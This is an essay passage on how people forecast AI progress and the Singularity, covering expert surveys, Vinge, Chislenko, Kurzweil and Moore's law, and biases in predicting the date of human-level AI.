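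In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered a question about scaling up current approaches, 76 per cent thought it was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. The gains of 2026 don't show whether they were right, because "current approaches" is vague and people can disagree about whether it includes reinforcement learning on long tasks.

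In a 2026 interview study of 25 researchers' views on automating AI research, the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. Company researchers may be better informed because they see unpublished results, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on rapid progress.

### Why some fields look on track

Forecasters can measure how fast processors improve, but they have no accepted unit for how well people understand the brain. They therefore tend to judge the whole project by its most measurable part. The lack of a measured trend can mislead sceptics too. In 1998 no graph showed that neural networks were about to become useful, and many people took this as a sign that they weren't.

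Chislenko thought people always plot the trend that is about to peak. They plotted population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and finally computer memory and speed. Each time, he wrote, all of history seemed to lead up to that trend. He compared such projections to once calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

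Vinge agreed that people pay most attention to the trends of the moment, but he thought computing was different because it had a plausible connection to superhuman intelligence. This is a good reason to plot computing power rather than the speed of aircraft, but it doesn't show that computing is the last thing missing.

Technology leaders surveyed for IEEE Spectrum's *The View from the Top* credited Moore's law with driving change as well as predicting it. Frank Levinson, of the optical-equipment company Finisar, compared it to the drummer on a slave ship: if a few rowers stop, their oars crash into everyone else's. Chip designers, equipment makers and software companies all prepare for the same next generation of chips, so a company that falls behind loses customers. From the 1990s until 2016, the industry published shared roadmaps that listed what each future generation would require.

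Nordmann objected to applying such a curve to fields that have no comparable plan. Kurzweil answered the charge of self-fulfilling prophecy by saying that computing was already growing exponentially, without an industry plan, before Moore described his law. That is a fair answer for the early machines, but it doesn't show that later progress would have kept to the same schedule without planning, or that it will continue if companies stop paying for it.

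Advocates may also prefer trends that support what they hope for. Vinge admitted that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs", and said that thinkers who deny any bias deceive themselves. He was especially wary of Yudkowsky's claim that the Singularity is both good and almost inevitable. He found it appealing, but noted that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

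According to the 2008 introduction in IEEE Spectrum, advocates choose dates for the Singularity early enough to save their own lives. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a version of this claim on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no sign that people tended to place it just before their own expected deaths. But the predictions clustered 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when people made them, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. People of all ages seem comfortable predicting that far ahead, perhaps because the date is close enough to be exciting but too far off to be checked soon.

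In 2008 Vinge suggested judging progress by which tasks only people can still do, rather than by the trend in any one field. He borrowed an image from Hanson, in which those tasks are land and the abilities of machines are a rising sea. By the end of the 1900s, he wrote, the continent had become an archipelago, and the question was whether any island was safe. This method avoids guessing whether neuroscience or software will matter more, since only the results count. It still favours what people can measure, because they can tell clearly when a machine has solved a mathematics problem or won a computer game, but much of a scientist's or a manager's work has no such clear test.
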